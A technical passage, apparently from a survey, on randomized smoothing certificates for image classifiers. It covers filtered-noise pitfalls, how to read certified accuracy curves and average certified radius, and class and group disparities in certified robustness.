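Certified radii on handwritten digits are now large enough that a perturbation within them might change which digit a person sees. At σ = 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 82% of the digits to a radius of 2.25. A perturbation of that size could turn five pixels from black to white, or twenty from black to mid-grey. On an image 28 pixels wide, that might be enough to close the gap at the top of an open 4 and make it look like a 9.

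The risk is much smaller for photographs, where a radius of 1.145 allows an average change of less than one grey level. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little unless you know the data, since every other sample might lie within that distance, or none. A developer can compare the radius with the data by measuring the distance from each test image to the nearest one with a different true label. If that distance is smaller than the certified radius, g must be wrong about at least one of the two images, unless the certificate is false. Passing this check does not prove that the radius is safe, because an edit smaller than the radius could still change what the picture shows.

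### Valid pixel values and filtered noise

The certificate still holds if the threat model excludes points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, and g may then be more robust than the certificate states. The difference should be small on most photographs. A change of length 1.145 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image alters each value by 0.003, so the limits restrict the attacker only where the picture is almost pure black or white. They restrict the attacker more on handwritten digits, where most pixels are at 0 or 1.

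The noisy copies also contain invalid values. At σ = 0.5, noise pushes even a mid-grey value out of range about a third of the time. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains which ways of handling invalid values preserve the radius formula.

The program can safely clip the noisy input by replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1 before it runs f. Clipping is then part of the base classifier, like the rounding step in Voráček and Hein's repaired procedure, so the theorem still applies. The same is true of the diffusion models in the Carlini design, which process each noisy copy after the program has drawn it. These steps may change the votes and therefore the radius, but the formula stays valid.

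Discarding invalid copies and counting votes only among the rest is riskier in general, because the share of copies that survive can differ between x and x + δ, and the usual proof doesn't account for this. Khilji and colleagues prove that the ordinary radius formula still holds if the set of permitted points is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set. The set of images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 is convex, so the formula applies to noise restricted to valid pixel values, though the restriction doesn't give a larger radius. In practice, a program would redraw each invalid value separately, because almost no complete noisy copy of a photograph would be valid.

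Other restrictions are not convex. The average of two natural photographs is usually not a natural photograph, so the proof does not cover a filter that keeps only natural-looking copies. It also does not cover one that keeps only the copies f labels with high confidence. In a one-dimensional example from Khilji and colleagues, with σ = 1, the filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1, and f labels the two sides differently. At the input −0.1, f gives 57.6% of the kept values the left-hand label. The ordinary formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

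The correct calculation counts discarded copies in the total. Suppose a filter rejects half the copies, and A receives 99% of the remaining votes. Ignoring sampling error, the ordinary formula gives a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. But A has only 49.5% of all the copies, and the other classes together have 0.5%. With these shares, the two-class formula gives no certificate, while the sharper formula gives a radius of 0.64.

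Khilji and colleagues found this error in the released image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that keeps only noisy copies labelled with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the released code gave the right label and a radius above 0.5 for 60.1% of the images. The corrected calculation certified 32.0%, fewer than the 39.2% for the same network without a filter. In a separate set of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the label changed inside the stated radius, at distances of 86% to 99% of a lower bound on that radius. A reader can detect this kind of filtering by checking whether the total vote count used to compute the radius is smaller than the number of noisy copies drawn. If it is, the developer has to prove that the ordinary formula still applies.

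## Reading certified accuracy curves and average radii

Papers and model cards rarely list the certified radius of every test image. They summarize the radii as a certified accuracy curve, the certified accuracy at one radius, or the average radius, and each summary leaves out some information.

### What the curve shows

To draw a certified accuracy curve, a developer runs CERTIFY on every test image and records whether the label was right and the certified radius. The curve's height at each radius r is the share of test images with the right label and a certified radius of at least r. Images with a wrong label or an abstention never add to the curve's height. If the label in the running example is right, that image counts at every radius up to 1.145.

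On Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 66% at a radius of 0 to 55% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 32% at 0.75, 22% at 1.0 and 8% at 1.5.

The curve's value at radius zero is roughly g's accuracy on unaltered images. It can be slightly lower because CERTIFY abstains when the leading class has half the votes or fewer, even if that class is right. This probably explains why the ImageNet curve at σ = 0.25 starts at 67%, while PREDICT labelled 69% of the images correctly using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

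The slope shows how many images have radii in a given range. In the CIFAR-10 example, 11% of the images have the right label and a radius between 0.5 and 0.75. If an operator expects changes of up to 0.5 but an attacker can make changes of up to 0.75, the operator loses the guarantee for about a quarter of the images it covered at 0.5.

Many curves drop suddenly to zero at the largest radius that the number of noisy copies can support. The sample size causes this drop, which is not evidence that g fails at that distance. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images to a radius of 0.75 but none to 1.0, because the maximum was 0.95. With fewer copies, the drop comes at a smaller radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* used 10,000 copies, which puts the maximum at 1.60 for σ = 0.5. At that noise level, it reports certified accuracy for the Carlini design of 11.2% at a radius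 of 1.5 and 0.0% at 1.75.

### Which images the percentage counts

The certified ratio is the share of images that receive a certificate at a given radius, whether or not the label is right. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08% for the same smoothed ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.14, so about one certificate in five is for a wrong label.

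An operator can measure the certified ratio on live inputs even though they have no true labels. But a table should not compare it with another method's certified accuracy.

Some papers compute certified accuracy by dividing by the number of certified inputs instead of the number of test inputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* calls this conditional certified accuracy and calls the usual figure absolute certified accuracy. In one experiment, methods predicted an angle, and a prediction within 10° counted as correct. At a radius of 0.15, three methods had absolute certified accuracies of 95%, 39% and 2%, but all three had conditional accuracies near 100%. A method that certifies very few inputs can therefore look excellent if only its conditional accuracy is reported.

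The same problem affects comparisons between certificates and attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* measures robustness under attack only on inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while its certified accuracy covers all inputs. The paper points out this difference, but attributes gaps of up to 30 percentage points to a conservative bound based on 200 noisy copies. Some of the gap could come from the different denominators. If a classifier labels 80% of inputs correctly, and all of those are certified and withstand the attack, its certified accuracy is 80% and its robustness under attack is 100%.

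### Sampling error in the percentage

Most papers plot approximate certified accuracy, which is approximate because any of the certificates it counts may be false. Cohen and colleagues' correction for this usually lowers the figure by a percentage point or less. The corrected bound holds for one radius at a time, but a developer who wants it to hold at ten radii at once can divide the permitted error by ten.

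Approximate certified accuracy can be well below the share of images that g classifies correctly and robustly, because each certified radius is only a lower bound on the true robust radius.

The choice of test images usually causes more error than false certificates do. If a share p of all images would pass, the share measured on m randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). With 500 images and p = 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points in each direction. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true value between about 45% and 53%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the standard error at p = 50% is half a percentage point.

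Cohen and colleagues took every hundredth image from the ImageNet validation set. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* used 500 images chosen at random. When two papers use different samples of 500, the standard error of the difference between their certified accuracies is about 3.2 points if both are near 50%, so a five-point lead could easily be chance.

Testing both classifiers on the same 500 images reduces the standard error of the difference between their accuracies, because images that both classifiers pass or both fail don't contribute to that difference. If the classifiers differ on 10% of the images, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

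### Curves that combine several models

Each noise level gives a different smoothed classifier with its own certified accuracy curve. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists the best result at each radius, and the classifier that achieves it changes as the radius grows.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Best at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 57% | 44% | 67% |
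| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 38% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 37% | 33% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 29% | 26% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

None of the three classifiers has both 67% accuracy on clean images and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0, though someone who reads only the last column might expect one to. The classifier that reaches 12% labels only 44% of clean images correctly.

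The system also can't switch to the best classifier after an attack, because it doesn't know how far the attacker moved the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports results for a single system that chooses the noise level from the input. With an off-the-shelf classifier on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 68.3% at radius zero, 41.3% at 0.5 and 19.9% at 1.0. Picking the best fixed noise level separately for each radius gave 86.6%, 57.0% and 28.6% with the same classifier.

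The combined curve is still a fair way to compare training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommend it for this purpose in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, since a developer who fixes a radius in advance can build the best classifier for that radius. But for a deployed system, the reader needs the curve for the one σ in use.

### The average certified radius

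The average certified radius (ACR) condenses a curve into one number. For m test images with certified radii R₁ to R_m,

ACR = (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ · 1[label i is right],

where the last factor is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Abstentions also count as zero.

ACR is equal to the area under the certified accuracy curve. An image with a radius of 1.145 raises the curve by 1/m from 0 to 1.145, so it adds 1.145/m to the area, which is exactly its share of the average. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* picks the noise level for each method by the area under this curve, so it selects by average radius over the radii it plots. (Confusingly, it uses the abbreviation "ACR" for absolute certified accuracy.)

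Dividing ACR by the largest certifiable radius gives the average height of the curve. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 noisy copies, that radius is 1.91, so an ACR of 0.76 means that certified accuracy averages about 40% over radii from 0 to 1.91. ACR therefore weights radii near the maximum as heavily as small ones, which suits very few threat models.

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR to evaluate smoothing. They first prove that, given enough noisy copies, a classifier that always returns the same class can have an ACR above any target, with confidence at least 1 − α.

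Among K classes, at least one accounts for 1/K or more of the test images. A classifier that always returns this class is correct on every noisy copy of those images, so it receives the maximum radius on each. Its ACR is therefore at least that radius divided by K, which grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

This could not happen in practice on a dataset with many classes. With ten equally common classes, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.19, well below that of any trained network in the paper at this noise level. It would need more than 10⁵² copies per image to reach 0.76.

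With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image | Higher ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
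| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | Constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p_A = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | Constant |

The ranking changes twice although neither classifier has changed. These reversals are small, with gaps below 1% at 100 and 200 copies. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.90, while the other's is about 1.26 and can never exceed 1.28, the radius for p_A = 0.9. By this measure, a classifier that ignores its input scores about 50% higher than one that labels every image correctly with a certified radius above 1.2.

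### Why easy images dominate the average

The constant classifier wins because the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by 0.7, from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 increases it by the same amount, because the radius stays at zero until p_A passes one half and then grows slowly.

In the running example, suppose a developer improves the network and the votes for A rise from 99,000 to 99,900. g already labelled this image correctly, and its radius grows from 1.145 to 1.50. Suppose the same change raises the votes for another image's correct class from 0 to 76,000. g used to label that image wrongly and now labels it correctly, with a radius of 0.35. Both improvements add about the same amount to ACR.

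The slope of the formula is the rate at which the radius grows with p_A. At σ = 1, this rate is about 2.5 when p_A is just above 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. Sun and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 copies it can exceed 1,000 when p_A is very close to 1. They add that this does not mean p_A is easier to raise on easy images. They ran experiments to answer the separate question of whether developers had in fact raised ACR by raising p_A on easy images.

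### What happened to the hard images

Researchers have relied heavily on the average certified radius (ACR). Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found 13 that proposed general smoothing methods and used CERTIFY. Ten of these customized the network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it alone, even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

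On CIFAR-10, the methods with higher ACR left more images with a p_A close to zero, and more with a p_A close to one, than plain Gaussian training does (training on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did). The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognize some difficult faces.

They also measured how much easy and hard images influence the network's weights during training, using the average gradient length and counting an image as easy if p_A was above one half. In plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the average for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones. For CAT-RS, a 2023 method that previously had the best ACR on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 4.28.

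To test whether neglecting hard images could by itself explain the progress in ACR, they made three changes to Gaussian training:

1. Partway through training, they discarded the images with a low p_A. At σ = 0.5 the cutoff was 0.4, and 80% of the training images remained.
2. They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius was large.
3. They replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same length that made the network err. Easy images then still had something to teach the network, and noise that already fooled it stayed as it was.

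The table compares the result with plain Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Radius | Plain Gaussian training | Sun and colleagues' recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| 0.50 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| 1.00 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.25 | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| 1.50 | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| 1.75 | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.760 |

The recipe raises ACR by 35%, but g's accuracy on clean images falls by 9.4 percentage points. The curves cross between radii of 0.25 and 0.5. A file converter that shifts each pixel value by one level makes a change of length 0.22 on these images, so an operator worried about one would do better using the network with the lower ACR. The median radius, where a curve crosses 50%, rises only from about 0.41 to 0.48, because it does not depend on how large the certified radii of the easiest images are.

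Sun and colleagues report the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested, but the lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.0 (0.844 against 0.815). The scores are 0.760 against 0.757 at σ = 0.5, and 0.564 against 0.562 at σ = 0.25, where the average of three repeat runs was 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, the recipe achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier gain over Gaussian training. Matching years of work with three simple changes is enough to support the argument, even where the lead is within the variation between runs.

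However, their breakdown of the recipe complicates the claim that higher ACR comes from neglecting hard images. With only the first two changes, ACR at σ = 0.5 rose from 0.562 to 0.672, while accuracy on clean images stayed almost the same (68.5%) and certified accuracy rose at every other radius in the table. Discarding hard training images thus did little harm to the test results. Accuracy fell by nine points when they added the third change, the search for damaging noise, which raised ACR again, to 0.760. ACR rose by similar amounts in both steps, so it did not reveal the loss of accuracy in the second.

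Sun and colleagues concede that certified accuracy at large radii has improved and that the field has made real progress. At a radius of 1.5 and σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 27.1% of the images, compared with 9.4% for plain Gaussian training. Their own recipe has also been useful, since in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* three of the four authors use a network from the earlier paper as their strongest classifier for large radii.

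### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose that papers publish the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with many noisy copies of each image, for example 100,000. For every p from 0.5 to 1, a paper would report the share of images on which f gives the correct class with probability at least p.

This distribution does not depend on α, and it hardly depends on the number of copies once there are enough of them, so a reader can work out the certified accuracy for other settings without running the network. For example, a developer using a small device might certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01. The correct class would need about 81 of the 100 votes. For the recipe above, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so that is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

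If one network has a larger share than another at every p, it is better for any number of copies and any α. Often neither network has the larger share at every p. At σ = 0.5, plain Gaussian training is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65, and for p below 0.75 the recipe is the worst of the seven methods compared. The comparison works only between networks with the same σ, because the same p_A gives a larger radius when σ is higher.

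At a fixed σ, the distribution of p_A across images contains almost the same information as a full certified accuracy curve, with a different horizontal axis. By the radius formula, a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to a p_A of 0.841, and a radius of 1.0 to 0.977. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve at that σ therefore shows that about 43% of the images have a p_A of at least 0.841 and about 22% have at least 0.977. A reader can make this conversion for any paper that publishes a detailed curve along with σ, α and the number of noisy copies, but can't recover the curve from an ACR.

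The proposal has had little visible effect on later papers. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues still used ACR as one of two main criteria, alongside certified accuracy at several radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates a histogram of p_A, but uses it to calculate how much the average radius falls with fewer noisy copies. Its formula uses the probability of the leading class and has no term for whether that class is correct, so a certificate for a wrong label would count in full.

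*Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports its main results as certified accuracy at a series of radii, without ACR or the distribution of p_A. Lin and colleagues also report certified accuracy at fixed radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) measures it at one radius, 0.25, with σ = 0.25. A single radius is even less informative than an average, because the ranking of two networks can reverse at the next radius. In the table above, plain Gaussian training leads by 2.8 points at 0.25 and trails by 3.9 at 0.5.

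## Breaking the results down by class

A certified accuracy curve averages over every class in the test set, so it can look good even when one class has almost no protection. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, at σ = 0.5. They used networks from Cohen and colleagues, trained with random noise, and from Salman and colleagues, trained on adversarial examples.

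| Radius | Random noise, all classes | Random noise, worst class | Adversarial examples, all classes | Adversarial examples, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.6% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 45.4% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

The 2% is one image out of 50. At a radius of 1.0, the share of images certified overall is nearly eight points higher with adversarial training, but still only one image in the worst class is certified. At 0.12, the overall figures are almost equal, and the worst class is ten points lower. Training that aims for a high ACR can neglect hard inputs, and these may be concentrated in a few classes.

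Chance explains only part of the gap. If every class had a true certified accuracy of 41.4%, the lowest of ten samples of 50 would typically be about 31%, well above the measured 14%.

Overall figures are even less informative when one class is rare. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested smoothed classifiers on HAM10k, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which benign lesions far outnumber malignant ones. One classifier labelled 83.1% of the images correctly but recognised only 0.8% of the malignant lesions.

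### How smoothing shrinks a decision region

A class's decision region is the set of inputs that receive its label. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) proves that smoothing with enough noise shrinks any decision region that fits inside a ball, as well as many narrow regions that extend to infinity.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let f return the middle class for every input between −1 and 1, and another class everywhere else. With σ = 1, half of the noisy copies of the input 1 fall above 1 and another 2.3% fall below −1. Only 47.7% stay inside the interval, so g returns the other class. g returns the middle class only for inputs between about −0.93 and 0.93.

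At the centre, the middle class receives a share 2Φ(1/σ) − 1 of the votes. This share falls to one half at σ = 1.48, and for any larger σ, g never returns the middle class. The table gives the certified radius at the centre, ignoring sampling error.

| σ | Where g returns the middle class | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 0.48 |
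| 1.25 | −0.74 to 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | nowhere | none |

More noise usually allows larger certified radii, but here it reduces the middle class's radii to zero and increases the surrounding class's. At the input 5, which is 4 away from the interval, the radius rises from about 4.0 at σ = 1 to about 4.5 at σ = 3. If most test inputs were like this one, the average radius would rise even though the smoothed classifier no longer predicted the middle class.

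With more than two classes, g can return a class that has less than half of the votes. If nine other classes shared the remaining votes equally, the middle class would still win at the centre until σ reached about 8. But CERTIFY would abstain once σ reached 1.48, because it requires the top class to have more than half of the votes. As σ grows, a class can therefore lose all its certificates well before g stops classifying it accurately.

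Regions vanish at lower noise levels in higher dimensions. For two classes, one of which occupies a ball of radius 1, Mohapatra and colleagues find that the ball's region vanishes when σ exceeds 0.65 in three dimensions, 0.18 in thirty and 0.14 in fifty. Noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, and when this length exceeds the ball's radius, most noisy copies land outside the ball. For CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, the ball would need a radius of about 28 to keep its region.

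Images with d pixel values between 0 and 1 all fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies within this ball has no certificates left at σ = 0.708, whatever the number of dimensions. (For large images, the exact limit is close to 0.5.) Yet Cohen and colleagues certified many ImageNet images at σ = 1.0. The regions of those classes must therefore extend far beyond the valid images, as expected after training on noisy ones. The theorem applies to compact regions, and a network trained on noise may have few of them.

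Regions that extend to infinity don't vanish, but a narrow one loses its tip. Suppose a class occupies a cone in the space of CIFAR-10 images, with sides at 45 degrees to its axis. At σ = 0.5, noise moves a typical copy of an image on the axis about 28 sideways, so g returns the class there only if the image is at least about 28 from the tip. This distance is proportional to σ. The same effect occurs in much wider cones. With ten classes and CIFAR-10's dimensions, the proof covers cones with sides up to 83.2 degrees from the axis, close to the 90 degrees at which a cone becomes a half-space with a flat boundary.

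### Accuracy by class as the noise increases

Mohapatra and colleagues also measured g's accuracy on each class of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, using networks trained at the same noise level that was used for smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | ACR | Mean radius, correctly labelled images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
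| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, ACR hardly changes, but accuracy in the worst class halves. The last column is even more misleading, because it keeps rising to 1.80, where g labels only about one image in eighty from the worst class correctly. g does badly on cats throughout. It labels 67% of them correctly at σ = 0.12 and 22% at σ = 1.0, where it still labels about 68% of ships correctly.

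All these networks were trained on noisy copies of the inputs, but the disparity remained. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that such training can only partly remove it. Training on noise tends to enlarge the regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage, but the two effects need not cancel. At high noise levels, the enlarged regions can take over those of neighbouring classes.

A dataset of the kind they analyse shows how this happens. Half of the examples belong to class A and are at 0. The rest belong to class B, with 45% of all examples at −1 and 5% at 30. An ordinary classifier puts a boundary halfway between the first two groups, at −0.5, and smoothing it at σ = 2.3 still gives every example the right label. If the classifier is trained on noisy copies instead, the groups at 0 and −1 overlap. A is slightly more common there, so the most accurate classifier for noisy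 inputs moves its boundary to −1.06. Only 49% of the noisy copies of an example at −1 then fall on B's side, so the smoothed classifier labels all of A correctly but only 10% of B, the examples at 30.

Training on more noisy copies of each image helped a little at first. At σ = 1.0, accuracy in the worst class rose from 22% with one copy to 28% with ten, and was 27% with 25. With 50 copies it dropped to 3%, and at σ = 0.5 it dropped from 52% to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper problem with training on noise. But extra copies only make the estimate of the same training objective more accurate, so a failed training run is at least as likely an explanation.

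### Disparity that was there before smoothing

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of up to 0.5 and found higher certified errors for cats and dogs than for cars and ships. They found the same order with adversarial training and give exact error rates for it. The attacks in the last column could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

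| Class | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Networks trained on clean images have a milder version of this problem, although Xu and colleagues write that they don't have it. In their table, such a network mislabels cats about six times as often as cars. Adversarial training widens the gap between the two error rates on unaltered images from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the error rate for cats is still about six times that for cars.

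Smoothing also widens accuracy gaps that already exist between classes, because it adds many more errors to the hard classes than to the easy ones. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 78% of its worst class and 96% of its best, a gap of 18 points. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, the gap grows to about 40 points, although the ratio of the worst class's error rate to the best's falls from 5.5 to 3.2.

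The results for cats are difficult to attribute to geometry alone. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), by Súkeník and colleagues, relays the explanation that cats lie mostly in bounded, convex regions, which shrink under smoothing, while ships lie in regions that expand. It calls the result a serious fairness issue that developers must address before fully using smoothing in practice. But cats are also the class that the ordinary network gets wrong most often, and noise may hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

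A developer can separate these causes by measuring three accuracies for each class:

1. An ordinary network on clean images gives the disparity that existed before any defence.
2. The noise-trained base classifier f on single noisy copies adds the effect of the noise and of training on it.
3. The smoothed classifier g adds the effect of the vote.

The vote can turn a small difference in accuracy between classes into a large one. Suppose f correctly labels 55% of the noisy copies of every ship and 45% of the noisy copies of every cat, and labels the remaining cat copies as dogs. The ten-point gap in f's accuracy becomes a 100-point gap in g's, because g labels every ship correctly and every cat as a dog.

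Smoothing a network that was not trained on noise makes these causes hard to tell apart. Mohapatra and colleagues tried this with one of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 98% on one class and 0% on more than three quarters of the classes, evidently because the network gave almost every noisy picture the same label. The network failed because the inputs were unfamiliar, so these results are weak evidence about the shapes of the classes.

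### Differences between groups of people

The groups that matter to an operator may not be the classes the system predicts. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) studied networks that predicted a person's age group from face photographs. They compared groups by race, gender and age in the UTKFace dataset, and by gender and age in the Adience dataset.

One study drew a certified accuracy curve for each group from smoothing radii and compared the area under it with the area for everyone else. On UTKFace, the area was smaller for people labelled Black and people aged 40 to 60 with all six networks. It was larger for people labelled Asian and children under 15. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 depended on the network. On Adience, the areas hardly differed by gender.

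This area is the group's ACR, so a group can score badly because the network is less accurate on it, even if its correctly classified images have ordinary radii. Race and age may also be correlated. If one racial group included more photographs of small children, whose age is easy to guess, its radii would be larger for that reason alone. Comparing racial groups within each age band would avoid this.

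Nanda and colleagues checked their method on a simple linear model, for which they could calculate exact distances to the decision boundary. Across 151 classes and groups from five versions of their datasets, smoothing correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 101 cases (67%), and adversarial attacks did so in 125 (83%). They warn that smoothing changes the network being measured, but this matters less to someone judging a certificate, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g.

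The networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face data, and these could persist to the end of training. A developer who starts from a public network may therefore inherit a disparity. Nanda and colleagues reduced the differences by adding a penalty for unequal robustness to the training objective. They call predicting age from a face a questionable task and use it only to show that such differences exist.

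### Training for the worst class

Jin, Huang and colleagues tried to improve the worst class directly. They start from g's confusion matrix, a table in which each column shows how often images of one class receive each wrong label. The sum of a column is that class's error rate. They prove that, with high probability over the training data, the error rate of the worst class on new images is at most

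μ · λ + a term for the network and the training set.

Here λ measures the overall size of the confusion matrix on the training images, and μ is at most the square root of the number of classes. In simulations with random matrices, μ was close to 1. The last term grows with the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images. It contains an unstated constant, so the bound gives no number that a developer could publish. The bound also concerns g's labels on unaltered images and does not guarantee a radius.

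The bound leads to a training method that reduces λ. Before each pass through the training data, the method estimates the confusion matrix from 100 noisy copies per image, then works out which confusions contribute most to λ and penalises those more heavily. The paper calls λ the largest eigenvalue, but its algorithm computes the largest singular value, and the two can differ greatly. If g labelled every cat "dog" and made no other mistakes, the largest eigenvalue would be 0 and the largest singular value 1.

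| Radius at σ = 0.5 | All classes, before | All classes, after | Worst class, before | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 59.8% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 26% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% |

The worst class gains three or four images out of 50 at the smaller radii, and one at a radius of 1.0. The gain in any single row could be luck, since a figure of 14% from 50 images has a standard error of about five percentage points. But the worst class also gains at other noise levels and with Salman and colleagues' network, so a real but modest improvement is likely. Overall certified accuracy hardly changes. The main drawback is the computation required, because estimating the confusion matrix takes five million runs of the network for each of the ten passes through CIFAR-10's training images.

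On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, certified accuracy in the worst class rose from 12% to 18% at a radius of 0.05 and from 2% to 4% at 0.15. But Jin, Huang and colleagues picked the worst class using the original network and then followed that same class, so a different class may have been the worst after the extra training.

### Weighing mistakes by their cost

An operator may care less about equal protection than about preventing one kind of mistake. For this purpose, Xin and colleagues define a cost-sensitive radius. The developer lists the wrong labels that would do harm for each true class, and p_C is the probability of the most likely label on that list. The radius is

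(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_C)).

The cost-sensitive radius uses the sharper multi-class formula, with the runner-up replaced by the most likely harmful label. Suppose g labels a lesion as one type of cancer with 60% of the votes, while another type gets 38% and "benign" gets 2%. At σ = 0.5, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.13. If only a change to "benign" would be harmful, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.58. The guarantee is narrower, because an attacker may still be able to change the label from one cancer to the other within that distance.

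The procedure computes both the cost-sensitive and the standard radius from the same votes and returns the larger. Each radius has a failure probability of at most α, but for the larger of the two, the usual argument can only prove a bound of 1.5α. A developer who wants to keep that bound at 0.001 should therefore set α = 0.00067.

Xin and colleagues also train the network to enlarge these radii. The table gives results at σ = 0.5 for the malignant lesions in HAM10k and for one CIFAR-10 class for which every wrong label counts as harmful.

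| Training method | CIFAR-10, overall accuracy | CIFAR-10, chosen class certified to 0.5 | HAM10k, overall accuracy | HAM10k, malignant lesions certified to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 65.4% | 22.3% | 82.9% | 11.8% |
| Gaussian with extra weight on costly examples | 64.2% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 19.7% |
| Xin and colleagues' method | 67.5% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 34.4% |

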